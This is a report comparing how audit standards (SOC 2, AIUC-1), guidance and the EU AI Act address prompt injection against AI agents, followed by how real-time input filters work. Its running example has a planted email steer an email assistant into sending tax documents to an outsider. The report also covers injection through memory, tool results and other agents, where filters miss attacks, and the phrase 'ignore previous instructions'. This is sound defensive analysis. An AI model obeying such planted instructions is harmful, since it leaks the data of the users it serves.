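People often explain SOC 2's omission of prompt injection by pointing out that the attack was unknown in 2017, when the AICPA wrote the criteria. But a security specialist could already have told the AICPA that hostile input can take over a program and that learned models are easy to fool. SQL injection was an old attack by then, and by 2013 machine-learning researchers had shown that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture.

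When the SOC 2 criteria were written, no widely used product took instructions in ordinary language from text it read. Voice assistants came closest. In April 2017, a Burger King television advertisement activated Google's smart speakers in viewers' homes by asking them about a hamburger. But the speakers could do too few things to cause much harm, so there was little reason to write an accounting standard around the problem.

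That explanation doesn't account for the period after February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues published their paper. The AICPA could have added a point of focus at any time without changing the criteria, as it had just done for ransomware. It proposed one in October 2026, four years after the previous revision. That revision came five years after the 2017 criteria, so the delay may reflect how often the AICPA revises its guidance. The AICPA may also have thought the criteria already covered the attack.

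### The case that the criteria already cover it

Many practitioners regard SOC 2 as neutral about technology. Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* calls it "technology-agnostic" and notes that auditors routinely apply it to AI-enabled systems. On this view, the criteria describe outcomes, such as keeping outsiders away from customers' data, so they still apply when attackers change their methods. A list of named attacks would need constant revision, and vendors might treat it as complete. The criteria do not name SQL injection either, but vendors are still expected to defend against it.

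The AICPA lists the technologies a company uses and the introduction of new services, products or technologies among the factors that create risk. A vendor that adds an agent to its product has introduced a new technology and should assess what could go wrong. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* advises companies to bring AI-specific risks into the existing framework.

Whether this is enough depends on how far the existing criteria require an auditor to look for prompt injection. The five most relevant common criteria seem to be three in the CC6 series, on access control, and two in CC7, on running systems and detecting problems.

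CC6.1 requires software and system design that control access to information to protect it from security events. An auditor could treat the email assistant as one more account and check what it can open. The 2022 points of focus encourage this because, according to EY, they extend to system and service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. That auditor might object that an assistant asked only to summarise an inbox can also open tax documents. But the auditor could just as well check that the assistant logs in securely and has the permissions its owner approved. In the example, the assistant has exactly those permissions, and the attacker makes it misuse them.

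CC6.6 requires a vendor to have access measures against threats from outside its system boundaries. The attacker's email comes from outside, so an auditor could count an input filter as one of these measures, alongside firewalls. This is perhaps the most natural place for filtering in the present criteria. However, the usual reading of CC6.6 concerns people and machines trying to get in, and a firewall and a login page satisfy it. The attacker in the example doesn't try to get in, and the mail system accepts the message like any other. By the time the assistant fetches it, the text is in a mailbox that the vendor's software treats as internal.

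An auditor could read CC6.8, the criterion on malicious software, as requiring the vendor to scan for injected instructions, since they make a system act for an attacker much as a virus does. But an email containing such an instruction is not software in the ordinary sense, and the vendor can meet the criterion with antivirus products that would not flag the email, just as they did not flag Proofpoint's hostile PDF. The criterion would fit the malicious OpenClaw skills much better.

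CC7.1 requires procedures to identify configuration changes that create new vulnerabilities, and to find out whether the system is susceptible to newly discovered ones. A vendor could reasonably apply this whenever it gives an agent a new tool, because a harmless summariser can leak data once it is able to send email. Most vendors, however, rely on scanners that compare their software with a list of published flaws. Such a list can include a flaw in a specific product, such as EchoLeak. It is much less useful for the general tendency of language models to follow instructions in what they read, which has no patch, so an agent with clean scan results can still be open to injection.

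Finally, CC7.2 requires the vendor to monitor its systems for anomalies that may indicate malicious acts. Roval AI's *SOC 2 for AI agents*, a vendor's guide to what auditors will ask, places monitoring for prompt injection and data theft under this criterion. An alert when the assistant writes to an address its user has never contacted would be good evidence, as would the log of an injection detector. But the vendor largely decides what counts as an anomaly. A monitor set up to look for failed logins would miss an attack in which the assistant opens a file and sends an email, because the assistant is authorised to do both. The criterion also requires the vendor to watch for attacks, but not to stop them in real time. A vendor that reviews its logs every Monday might satisfy it but discover the theft of the tax documents too late to prevent it.

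An auditor may adopt any of these readings but doesn't have to. One who already knows about prompt injection will probably consider it under one of the criteria, but one who doesn't can follow the criteria conscientiously and never come across it. Two vendors could therefore receive equally favourable opinions even though only one inspects the mail its agent reads. A careful customer could find the difference in a Type 2 report's list of tests, but only if they knew which tests should be there.

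Of the existing SOC 2 categories, processing integrity, rather than security, may be the best match for prompt injection. The AICPA defines it partly as freedom from "unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation", which fairly describes what an injection does to an agent's work. But processing integrity is optional. A vendor can leave it out of the audit but still has to meet the common criteria.

The neutrality argument explains why no criterion mentions prompt injection. It is less convincing as a reason for leaving the attack out of the points of focus, where the AICPA included antivirus software, patches and threats to data recovery. Points of focus help people apply a general criterion to a specific situation, and people especially need that help with an attack in which every login is valid and no software is malicious.

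### The drafts of October and November 2026

In late October 2026, the AICPA published an exposure draft (a proposal open to public comment) of criteria to replace those of 2017. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data, and automated decision-making. Amy Pawlicki, the AICPA's vice-president for assurance innovation, told Umesh's publication that the revisions should help the criteria "adapt to rapidly evolving technologies".

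The draft would cut the number of criteria from 61 to 50, and the common criteria from 33 to 20, mainly by merging ones that overlap. According to Fitzgerald, it adds no category or criterion for AI, but adds AI to the points of focus. Fitzgerald cites an analysis that found AI language under 17 of the 50 criteria, including 12 of the common ones. The AICPA would thus keep the criteria neutral and name the threats in the guidance.

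Fitzgerald places prompt injection under the proposed CC5.6, in the access series, which is currently CC6. This fits Narisetty and colleagues' view that injection is mainly a problem of who may cause an action. The placement alone doesn't prove that the AICPA shares their view, because the current access series also contains the criterion on malicious software. The AICPA also hasn't published a table matching the current criteria to the proposed ones.

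Neither Fitzgerald nor Umesh mentions input filtering when describing the draft. Fitzgerald advises vendors to document how they defend against prompt injection, monitor their models and validate outputs that customers rely on. A vendor could defend against prompt injection by filtering inputs, limiting the agent's tools or making the user approve every outgoing email. Even if the final text mentioned filtering, it would do so in a point of focus, so the vendor could still choose another control.

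The term "prompt manipulation" could also cause trouble because it could cover both a user who types a jailbreak and an outsider who plants text in an email. A vendor might therefore show an auditor a filter on the chat box and leave everything the agent fetches unchecked. According to the draft, guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still in development. It would make sense for that guidance to specify which inputs an auditor should examine.

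Some of the other proposed points cover issues related to prompt injection. Fitzgerald reports that CC3.2 would bring AI into the vendor's risk assessment, and that CC5.3 would address AI tools that staff use without approval. CC8.1, on suppliers, would cover third-party components, which the draft defines broadly enough to include AI models and plugins. That would give auditors a clearer basis for asking how a vendor checks the plugins its agent can load. A determined auditor could have raised all of these issues under the old criteria, as with prompt injection, but the draft mostly makes it more likely that an ordinary auditor will.

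The AICPA is accepting comments on the criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, they would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors could adopt them earlier. Schellman, a SOC 2 audit firm, expects the final version in 2027 and cautions that the text may change before then. Customers may wait longer to see any effect, because a vendor that does not adopt early and begins a twelve-month Type 2 period on 1 January 2028 would not receive its report until 2029, more than six years after prompt injection was named. Fitzgerald adds that accounting firms may disagree on which criteria apply when a period spans the start date.

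A second proposal would revise the criteria for the system description that vendors provide at the front of a SOC 2 report. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported on 17 November that the AICPA was asking for comments on the proposal. The change could matter to buyers of agents as much as the points of focus do, because a customer needs to know that the product contains an agent, what the agent reads, which tools it can use and whose model it runs on to judge whether the tested controls are relevant. According to EY, the AICPA had already pressed vendors in 2022 to describe their main commitments in enough detail, and warned that merely referring to a description published elsewhere is often insufficient.

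It is uncertain how much either change would reduce breaches. The University of Waterloo panel noted in 2025 that academics had rarely studied SOC reports and that most articles by practitioners were opinion. It suggested, among other research, studying security incidents at companies that already had a SOC 2 report. The panel also raised the possibility of a separate "SOC for AI", and the AICPA has since moved partly in that direction. According to the Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, the AICPA is piloting an assurance certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and expects a full launch in early 2027.

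## What do newer standards and laws ask for?

The AICPA's partner in that pilot, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a venture-backed startup that sells insurance for AI agents. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for them. Under SOC 2 a vendor chooses its own controls, whereas AIUC-1 provides a list, including B005, "Implement real-time input filtering". Despite that title, the details of B005 don't give a buyer grounds to assume that a certified agent has a filter against prompt injection.

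### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society, which covers misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The 15 July 2026 release contains 51 requirements, not counting two that AIUC has merged into others. The text is an appendix to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

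To get an agent certified, a vendor gathers evidence about it. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC assesses the controls that apply. AIUC runs technical tests on the agent, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats its tests every quarter in between, according to Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser is a cybersecurity executive who has written about several earlier certifications, including SOC 2.

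AIUC also revises the standard quarterly, whereas the AICPA went four years between revisions of its guidance. In the first quarter of 2026, for instance, AIUC merged a requirement to document approvals of system changes into a broader one on accountability. Frequent revision makes sense for a threat that changes quickly, but two vendors with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different versions of the standard.

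Each AIUC-1 requirement consists of several controls. AIUC introduces core controls with "this should include" and supplemental ones with "this may include". Core controls are mandatory once the requirement applies to the agent, even though "should" marks a recommendation in ISO standards.

### B005, control by control

*Implement real-time input filtering* (myctrl.tools, April 2026), a copy of B005, lists five controls and the evidence an auditor would typically see for each.

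| Control | What the vendor does | Status | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B005.1 | Connects automated moderation tools that filter inputs before they reach the model | Core | Screenshot of the tool's configuration, rules, actions and thresholds |
| B005.2 | Documents its choice of tools and thresholds | Supplemental | A document giving the reasons |
| B005.3 | Tells users when the filter has blocked their input | Supplemental | Screenshot of the message |
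| B005.4 | Logs flagged prompts, within the limits of privacy law | Supplemental | Screenshot of the logging system |
| B005.5 | Reviews the filter's performance from time to time and adjusts it | Supplemental | Report or dashboard with dated changes |

The July release has the same wording for all five controls.

To meet B005.1, a vendor can use another company's moderation service, write its own rules, or do both. A typical service scores each text for each kind of harmful content, and the vendor decides which scores trigger a warning or a block. Under B005.1, these thresholds should reflect the type and severity of the risk. It doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate, so a vendor could choose thresholds that almost no text exceeds.

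B005.2 would make such a choice visible because it requires the vendor to explain its thresholds. An auditor reading the explanation would also have a good chance to notice that it never mentions injection.

B005.3 is simple to apply to a chatbot, because the user who typed the blocked text can rephrase it. When an agent summarizes email, someone other than the user wrote the blocked text. The user still needs to know that the filter removed a message, particularly if the message was legitimate. The typical evidence for the control is error messages and warning dialogs, which suggests that it was written with a chat window in mind.

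The logs in B005.4 are the best evidence that the filter ran. B005.5 is the only one of the five controls that addresses whether the filter works, covering accuracy, speed, false alarms and missed attacks. Missed attacks are much harder to count than false alarms, because the vendor has to find them by some means other than the filter. A vendor can skip both B005.4 and B005.5 and still meet B005.

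### What a screenshot can prove

A vendor can therefore meet the core of B005 with a screenshot of a configuration file, a settings page or a piece of code. The screenshot shows that a filter was configured that day. The auditor cannot tell whether the filter was running on other days, whether it inspects every input, or what share of attacks it would flag. B005's evidence is due only once every 12 months, whereas a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a whole period.

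Screenshots are common in compliance work, and they are reasonable evidence for a control whose effect is well understood. If a settings page shows that staff must use two-factor authentication, an auditor knows roughly what protection that gives. A screenshot is weaker evidence for an injection detector, because two products with identical settings pages may catch very different shares of attacks.

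### Which filter, and which input

B005 refers to "automated moderation tools", and the examples in the April copy are OpenAI's Moderation API, Claude's content filtering, and products from VirtueAI, Hive and Spectrum Labs. These are largely moderation filters. OpenAI's service, for example, scores text for hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and similar categories, but not for prompt injection. A request to forward last month's sales figures would score close to zero in every category, even if an attacker wrote it.

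The text is also somewhat unclear about which inputs the vendor has to filter. B005.1 covers inputs "before they reach the foundation model", which on a plain reading includes an email or web page that an agent fetches. But the April copy tells the auditor to look for the evidence under "User LLM input filtering logic", and the supplemental controls refer to prompts and to users whose inputs the filter blocks. An auditor could reasonably conclude that a filter on the chat box is enough.

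Suppose the vendor of the email assistant takes that view. It puts a moderation filter on the box where employees type, sets it to block violent and sexual content, and sends the auditor a screenshot of the settings. This matches the core control and its typical evidence almost exactly. When an employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the filter rightly passes the request. The software then fetches the attacker's email and sends it straight to the model, because no filter inspects tool results. Applying the same filter to tool results would probably not help, since an instruction to send tax documents to a stranger contains no violent or sexual content.

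A stricter auditor could object that the fetched email is also an input. A more careful vendor could run an injection detector on everything the model reads, which would also satisfy B005.1, because the requirement allows custom rules and lists tools only as examples. A customer who saw only the certificate could not tell the two vendors apart.

### Whether B005 is mandatory

The April copy lists B005 as optional, for agents that generate text, voice or images. Vendors select which optional requirements to include in their AIUC-1 audits, as AIUC indicates by describing certain evidence as available only "when selected". So in April 2026 a vendor could apparently get an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent with no input filter. If the vendor selected B005, only the first of its five controls was mandatory.

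The latest status this report has for B005 is from April 2026. The July text in AIUC's filing doesn't label items as mandatory or optional, and AIUC refers readers to its online registry for those labels. The standard is revised quarterly, so B005's status may have changed since April. A buyer can settle the question for a particular agent by asking the vendor which release its auditor used and whether the audit included B005.

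An appendix to AIUC's filing matches AIUC-1 controls to the Financial Stability Board's proposed practices. For cyber risk, AIUC lists adversarial testing, access control, limits on what agents can do, tests of tool calls and other controls, but not B005, the input filter. AIUC calls the list illustrative, so the omission doesn't establish that B005 is optional, but it is slight evidence that AIUC doesn't regard the filter as one of its main defences.

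### The requirements around B005

Several other requirements deal with prompt injection more directly. B001 requires a third party to run adversarial tests, including prompt injection, at least quarterly. B002 requires monitoring that detects injection attempts and alerts staff, and a quarterly review of the detection rules. B006 requires technical restrictions on which services and systems an agent can reach, and alerts when it tries to reach others.

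B002 mentions prompt injection, but a vendor can meet its core controls by detecting the attack afterwards. Inspecting text before the model processes it is only a supplemental control under B002, to be applied "where feasible". B005 requires inspection before processing, but doesn't require it to look for injection. Real-time injection detection is therefore not a core control under either requirement, although most people would expect it from B005's title.

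In the email example, a vendor could meet B002 with an alert that reached its security team an hour after the tax documents had been sent. The alert would still be useful, because the team could warn the employee and block the sender, but a buyer would expect real-time filtering to act sooner.

The requirements on tool calls would probably do more to stop the documents from being sent out. D003 requires the vendor to check and authorise tool calls, for example by allowing only approved functions and inspecting the details of each call before it runs. It also requires limits on how often an agent can use a tool without supervision. A rule against sending attachments to unfamiliar addresses would fit under D003. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control. D004 adds quarterly outside tests of tool calls, including attempts to make the agent take unauthorised actions.

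One supplemental control under B006 is to scan an agent's skills, rules and other configuration files for injected instructions. This is more relevant to the malicious OpenClaw skills than anything in B005, though a scanner that looked only for injected instructions might have missed them.

A certificate could therefore be informative about prompt injection even if the audit left out B005, mainly because of the adversarial tests. How much a buyer can learn from it depends on how hard the testers tried and whether the buyer can see the results. AIUC itself seems to favour a broad approach. It proposed outcomes to the Financial Stability Board for agents at banks, including that a system should prevent or detect prompt injection and manipulation through external content or memory. This wording is much closer to a SOC 2 criterion than to B005, as it does not specify an input filter.

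### The joint offering with the AICPA

Bramwell (2026) reported on 19 October in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and AIUC had partnered on a new assurance certification. The two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

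Combining the two makes sense because each covers what the other handles poorly. A SOC 2 audit of the email vendor would examine its two-factor authentication, encryption and handling of former employees' accounts. The AIUC-1 part would test whether a planted email can make the assistant misbehave. A customer needs to know about both, because a former employee who can still log in to the server is a risk even if the agent is well defended.

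Accountants will have to do at least part of the work, because only a CPA can issue a SOC 2 report. The same firm could plausibly also do the AIUC-1 audit. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation from AIUC, lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other AIUC-1 auditors, and several of them already issue SOC 2 reports. Under ordinary AIUC-1 certification, AIUC would still test the agent and issue the certificate. It matters whether AIUC keeps both jobs in the joint offering, because its several roles are the most controversial part of the scheme.

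The joint offering doesn't make input filtering a SOC 2 criterion, and the AICPA's proposed revision of the criteria is a separate project. If B005 is optional at full launch and the joint version follows the same rules, a vendor could pass the combined review without a filter.

### Zeltser's objections and AIUC's reply

Zeltser regards an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody has tested agent-specific controls. He questions how far customers can rely on the certificate, partly because of its scope. The standard does not define an AI agent, so each vendor can choose which product to certify and which tools, data flows and setting the audit covers. The vendor of the email assistant could certify a version that only reads and summarises, then sell customers a version that also sends mail. The certificate would be accurate for the first version, but customers would be using a much riskier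 one.

AIUC evidently sees the danger. Its filing to the Financial Stability Board proposes separate definitions for an AI agent and for the larger system around it, which includes its tools, memory, permissions and human supervisors. AIUC advises banks to reassess an agent after a change to the model, system prompt, tools or permissions, and warns that a provider's certificate doesn't show that an agent is properly configured in the bank's own systems. The advice is sound, and in giving it AIUC more or less concedes Zeltser's point about scope. Banks have specialists who can follow it, but a small company that buys an email assistant probably doesn't.

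Zeltser's objection about auditors also applies to SOC 2, where the vendor chooses its auditor and audit firms compete for repeat business. Some firms have promised "fast and easy" audits, which he says has threatened the credibility of SOC reports. An AIUC-1 auditor under the same pressure might accept a screenshot without checking the control it shows. AIUC's own technical tests should reduce this risk, because a vendor can't get easier tests by switching auditors. But they don't help with requirements that rest on documents alone, and the core evidence for B005 is nearly all documents.

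Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the most consequential problem. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which helped inflate the ratings. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, relies on accredited certification bodies, and the AICPA governs SOC 2. But AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's own authority when Zeltser wrote.

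AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a serious answer. Unlike AIUC, the rating agencies did not insure the bonds they rated, and insurers have often improved safety by refusing to cover careless customers.

The strength of the incentive depends on facts that the reply leaves open. It works only for certified vendors that also buy AIUC's insurance, and it weakens as AIUC passes more of the risk to other insurers. AIUC also has a reason to be lenient, because it earns income from certification now, while claims may take years. Victims who never notice an attack like EchoLeak won't make a claim, so AIUC could certify agents that leak data without any effect on its accounts.

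In the filing, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC too, because if its quarterly tests overlook some kind of injection, every agent it has certified may be open to the same attack.

The standard has still gained outside support, including the AICPA's partnership. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud services, announced that it was adding AIUC-1 certification to its STAR Registry, a public list of providers and their security assessments. It said buyers can use the new designation to find providers that have "demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". AIUC is more cautious, and writes that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. The Cloud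 Security Alliance also hosts an overview of AIUC-1, but this is not an independent endorsement, because the overview also appears on the website of Schellman, which sells AIUC-1 audits.

### Other standards and guidance

AIUC-1 is unusual in having both a requirement with input filtering in its title and an accompanying certificate. Other texts either describe input filtering but don't require it, or hold vendors to a general outcome without specifying a filter.

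Much of the detailed guidance comes from non-profit groups. OWASP publishes a well-known Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models, and the AI Exchange, a longer reference work that includes the chapter *Input threats*. The Cloud Security Alliance has an AI Controls Matrix, and its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) explains the matrix for companies that build AI products. *Model Input Filtering and Sanitisation* is a control from the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), through which banks and technology companies share software and standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has three relevant projects at different stages.

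| Text | Kind | What it contains on input filtering |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, requirement B005 | Certifiable private standard | Filtering with moderation tools; optional in April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable international standard | No specific control; the company selects controls according to its risks |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, 2025 edition | Guidance | Input and output filtering, as one of seven measures against injection |
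| OWASP AI Exchange | Guidance | A control on handling input and output to counter prompt injection |
| AI Controls Matrix | Voluntary framework; vendors can assess themselves against it | A control on validating input |
| FINOS control on model input | Voluntary catalogue | Filtering before text reaches the model, with direct and indirect injection among the threats |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Draft guidance (2025) | Outcomes for managing cyber risk; no obligation to filter |
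| NIST control overlays | Guidance in development | Adapts a catalogue that already has a control on checking inputs |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme to develop standards | No requirements of its own |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Measures against manipulated inputs "where appropriate"; no specific filter |

FINOS comes closest to what a buyer might expect B005 to be. Its objective is to inspect input before it reaches the model and filter out adversarial queries. It lists prompt injection as a related threat and explains that the attack may come from the user or from external sources that the model takes in. A hate-speech filter on the chat box would not easily meet that objective. The objective isn't binding, but a bank could write the same words into a supplier contract.

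The OWASP Top 10 ranks prompt injection first. Besides filtering, the 2025 edition recommends limiting the agent's privileges, requiring human approval for risky actions, marking external content and testing with simulated attacks. It also warns that there may be no foolproof method of prevention. A vendor that relies on filtering alone follows only a small part of this advice.

OWASP's AI Exchange recommends that a company's logs record the input, any detection signals, any filtering or blocking, and the model version in use. An auditor could use such a log to check whether the filter was running on a given day and what it did with a given email. Under B005, the equivalent log is supplemental. OWASP also notes that companies usually pair detection with a response they have decided in advance, which would spare the email vendor from having to work out what to do after learning of an attack.

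The AI Controls Matrix is broader, with 18 domains that range from auditing to the management of staff devices. The Cloud Security Alliance gives separate guidance to application providers, the companies that build products on a model, and makes them responsible for controls in what they develop and offer. So the vendor of the email assistant can't leave prompt injection to the company that supplied the model. This makes it harder for companies to avoid responsibility, as they commonly do, by assuming that another company in the chain has installed the filter.

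### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for certifying how an organisation manages AI. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data and suppliers. An annex lists 38 controls, none of which is specifically about input filtering or prompt injection. A company decides which controls it needs and must justify any it leaves out.

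A company that takes the process seriously should find the risk anyway when it assesses an agent that reads strangers' email. The auditor then checks that the company has a sensible process for dealing with the risk, which may or may not lead to a filter. Zeltser also writes that ISO 42001 targets the management system rather than the agent's behaviour, and he advises buyers to look for both certificates. Sensiba tells AI companies that the two overlap in governance and data security and that companies can pursue both at once, but Sensiba sells audits and so has an interest in recommending two.

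### NIST's three projects

The US government and many large companies build their own rules on NIST's guidance, though NIST does not certify products and most companies can ignore the guidance without penalty. In 2025, NIST released a draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes, much like SOC 2's criteria, so a vendor could achieve some of them with a filter or by other means.

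The control overlays may eventually have more effect on filtering. US federal agencies have to use NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which includes a control on checking the validity of information that enters a system. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of technology, and in August 2025 NIST proposed a set for AI, with separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. The existing control on inputs suits a form that expects a date or a postcode, because software can reject anything in the wrong format. It gives an agency little help with an email, which can contain any text. If an overlay specified what checking an email or web page involves for an agent, agencies would have a firm basis for demanding those checks from suppliers.

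NIST started the AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to encourage common standards and protocols for agents and to support research on their security and identity. The initiative could produce a requirement for input filtering or a standard way to test filters, but it has nothing yet for vendors to comply with.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only law in the comparison. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting a weakness, which describes prompt injection fairly well. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

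The phrase about inputs comes from research on fooling image classifiers, and the Act links it to that field's term, "adversarial examples". The European Commission used similar wording in its April 2021 proposal, a year before Preamble's report to OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that a model hasn't made a mistake in this sense when it obeys a planted instruction, because it read the instruction correctly and followed it. The broader duty to resist outsiders probably covers the attack anyway.

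Article 15 lets providers choose their own measures, as long as these suit the circumstances and the risks. A provider could cite an input filter, strict limits on tools, human review or some combination. European standards bodies are responsible for the technical detail, and a provider that follows a standard recognised under the Act is presumed to comply. Any real obligation to filter would therefore more likely come from those standards than from the Act itself.

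The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for standalone high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them. According to Modulos (2026), a company that sells AI governance software, an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Standalone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover has until 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, a provider that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

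Whether an agent falls under Article 15 depends on its purpose, not on how easily someone could attack it. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the law would generally apply to the CV-scoring system in David C's example. The provider would need a defence against the candidate's hidden line by December 2027. An assistant that summarises email is usually not high-risk, even if it can open tax documents and send them to strangers. Its vendor has no duty under Article 15 to defend it against a planted email, unless an employer uses it for a high-risk purpose such as evaluating staff.

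## How does a real-time input filter work?

A vendor filtering its agent's input has to decide which text to inspect, how to recognise an attack and what to do with text that looks like one. Most of the standards leave these decisions to the vendor. The decisions matter because a filter can work as its maker intended and still let the attacker's email through to the assistant.

### One email, step by step

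Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the inbox, and the mail software returns the attacker's email with the other messages. The program that runs the agent sends this text to the filter and waits for a verdict before adding any of it to the model's input. Engineers call this step capture, and it is easy to get wrong because the filter checks only what the program sends it.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails. A developer's system prompt can look much like an attack because both tell the model what it is and how to behave. AWS therefore asks developers to put tags around the user's part of the input. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, two of the methods for calling a model do not filter prompt attacks if the developer leaves out the tags. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* also recommends using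 a new random label in the tags for every request, so that an attacker can't predict the tag that ends the checked part.

The next step is normalisation, in which software converts the text to a standard form so that odd spacing, invisible characters or web page formatting codes don't hide a sentence from the filter. AWS advises developers to normalise user input in their own code before it reaches the model. A hosted filter may not do all of this. Google's Model Armor, for example, does not decode text in Base64 (a common way of writing data as letters and digits) or several other encodings, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. If the agent could read such text, its developer has to decode it before the filter runs.

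The filter then has to split long texts. Prompt Guard 2, a small downloadable detector from Meta, can process at most 512 tokens at a time, or about 2,000 characters of English. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* recommends cutting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. A cut in the middle of an instruction could leave two halves that both look harmless, so it makes sense to overlap neighbouring segments.

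Splitting also raises the number of false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one segment in nearly 10% of harmless ten-segment emails (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The true figure is probably lower because segments of the same email resemble each other, but the false alarm rate per segment still understates the rate per email.

The detector gives each segment a score, usually between 0 and 1. In an example from Meta, a short greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The filter lets the email through if its highest score is below a threshold the vendor has set. If the score is above the threshold, the filter can add a warning, redact the suspect passage, replace the text with a notice or block the request.

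The unit of text a filter checks also determines how much it removes. AWS's guide to filtering with its toolkit for building agents, *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, includes sample code that replaces a flagged tool result with a short notice that a guardrail blocked the content. If the mail tool returns 20 unread messages as a single result, one planted email that gets flagged would keep the other 19 out of the summary. An attacker could use this to keep an employee from seeing their mail. A vendor can avoid the problem by checking each message separately.

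Finally, the filter logs what it did. According to AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, a good log records the input, the output, the scores, the type of intervention, and the agent and user involved, and is kept in storage that reveals tampering. Model Armor customers have to enable logging themselves. A filter's log may contain private email, so the vendor has to protect it as carefully as the mailbox.

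### Every place where text enters

A filter that checks only what the employee types misses the attacker's email, which arrives later as a tool result. AWS places agents with only this filter at the lowest of its five maturity levels, because these agents treat everything except the user's message as trusted.

AWS lists five kinds of input to check: user messages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, retrieved content and whatever the agent reads from memory. The filter should also check tool descriptions. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's context at each turn includes a list of available tools. If another company supplies a tool, that company may also have written its description.

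| Text that enters the model | Example in the email assistant | When to inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The employee's request, including pasted text and prompts filled in by a link | Before the model starts the task |
| Retrieved documents | Company files that a search adds to the request | On retrieval, and if possible on storage |
| Tool results | Fetched emails, calendar entries and web pages | After every tool call, before the result joins the sequence |
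| Tool descriptions | A supplier's explanation of its calendar tool | On connection, and after every change |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | When the agent saves a note and when it reads one |
| Messages from other agents | A summary by an agent that has been reading the web | On arrival |

An agent's memory is hard to filter because the harm may come from the combined effect of what accumulates there, as in the attack on OpenClaw. Model Armor examines each prompt and response independently and keeps no conversation history, so it would be a poor defence against such an attack.

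Hossain and colleagues count messages between agents as a separate channel of attack, through planted messages and impersonation. An agent that has followed an injected instruction may also pass it on in its own words. The second agent then receives a fluent request from an agent it normally works with, and the request may contain little of the attacker's original wording for a detector to recognise.

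A filter at these points cannot flag every instruction, because an agent has to follow some of them to finish its task. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a tool result that tells the agent to confirm a step by entering a code sent to the user's inbox. The detector therefore has to separate instructions that serve the user from those that serve somebody else, and detectors differ mainly in how much information they have to do this.

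### Pattern rules

A pattern rule looks for particular words or for text in a particular format. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden phrases. A regular expression is more flexible because it describes a set of similar strings, such as all those that look like a card number. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists both kinds of filter, though it offers regular expressions for finding sensitive data rather than attacks.

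Rules run quickly and take little compute, and they are the only kind of detector an auditor can read to work out what it will flag. FINOS's *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering* describes them as effective for well-defined patterns such as email addresses but less so for subtle injections. People can word the same request in many ways, and a rule covers only the wordings its author thought of.

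Rules also flag harmless text. Fewer than half of the matches in the phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues were real injections. A company whose staff read security newsletters would soon see false alarms when a newsletter quotes an injection phrase.

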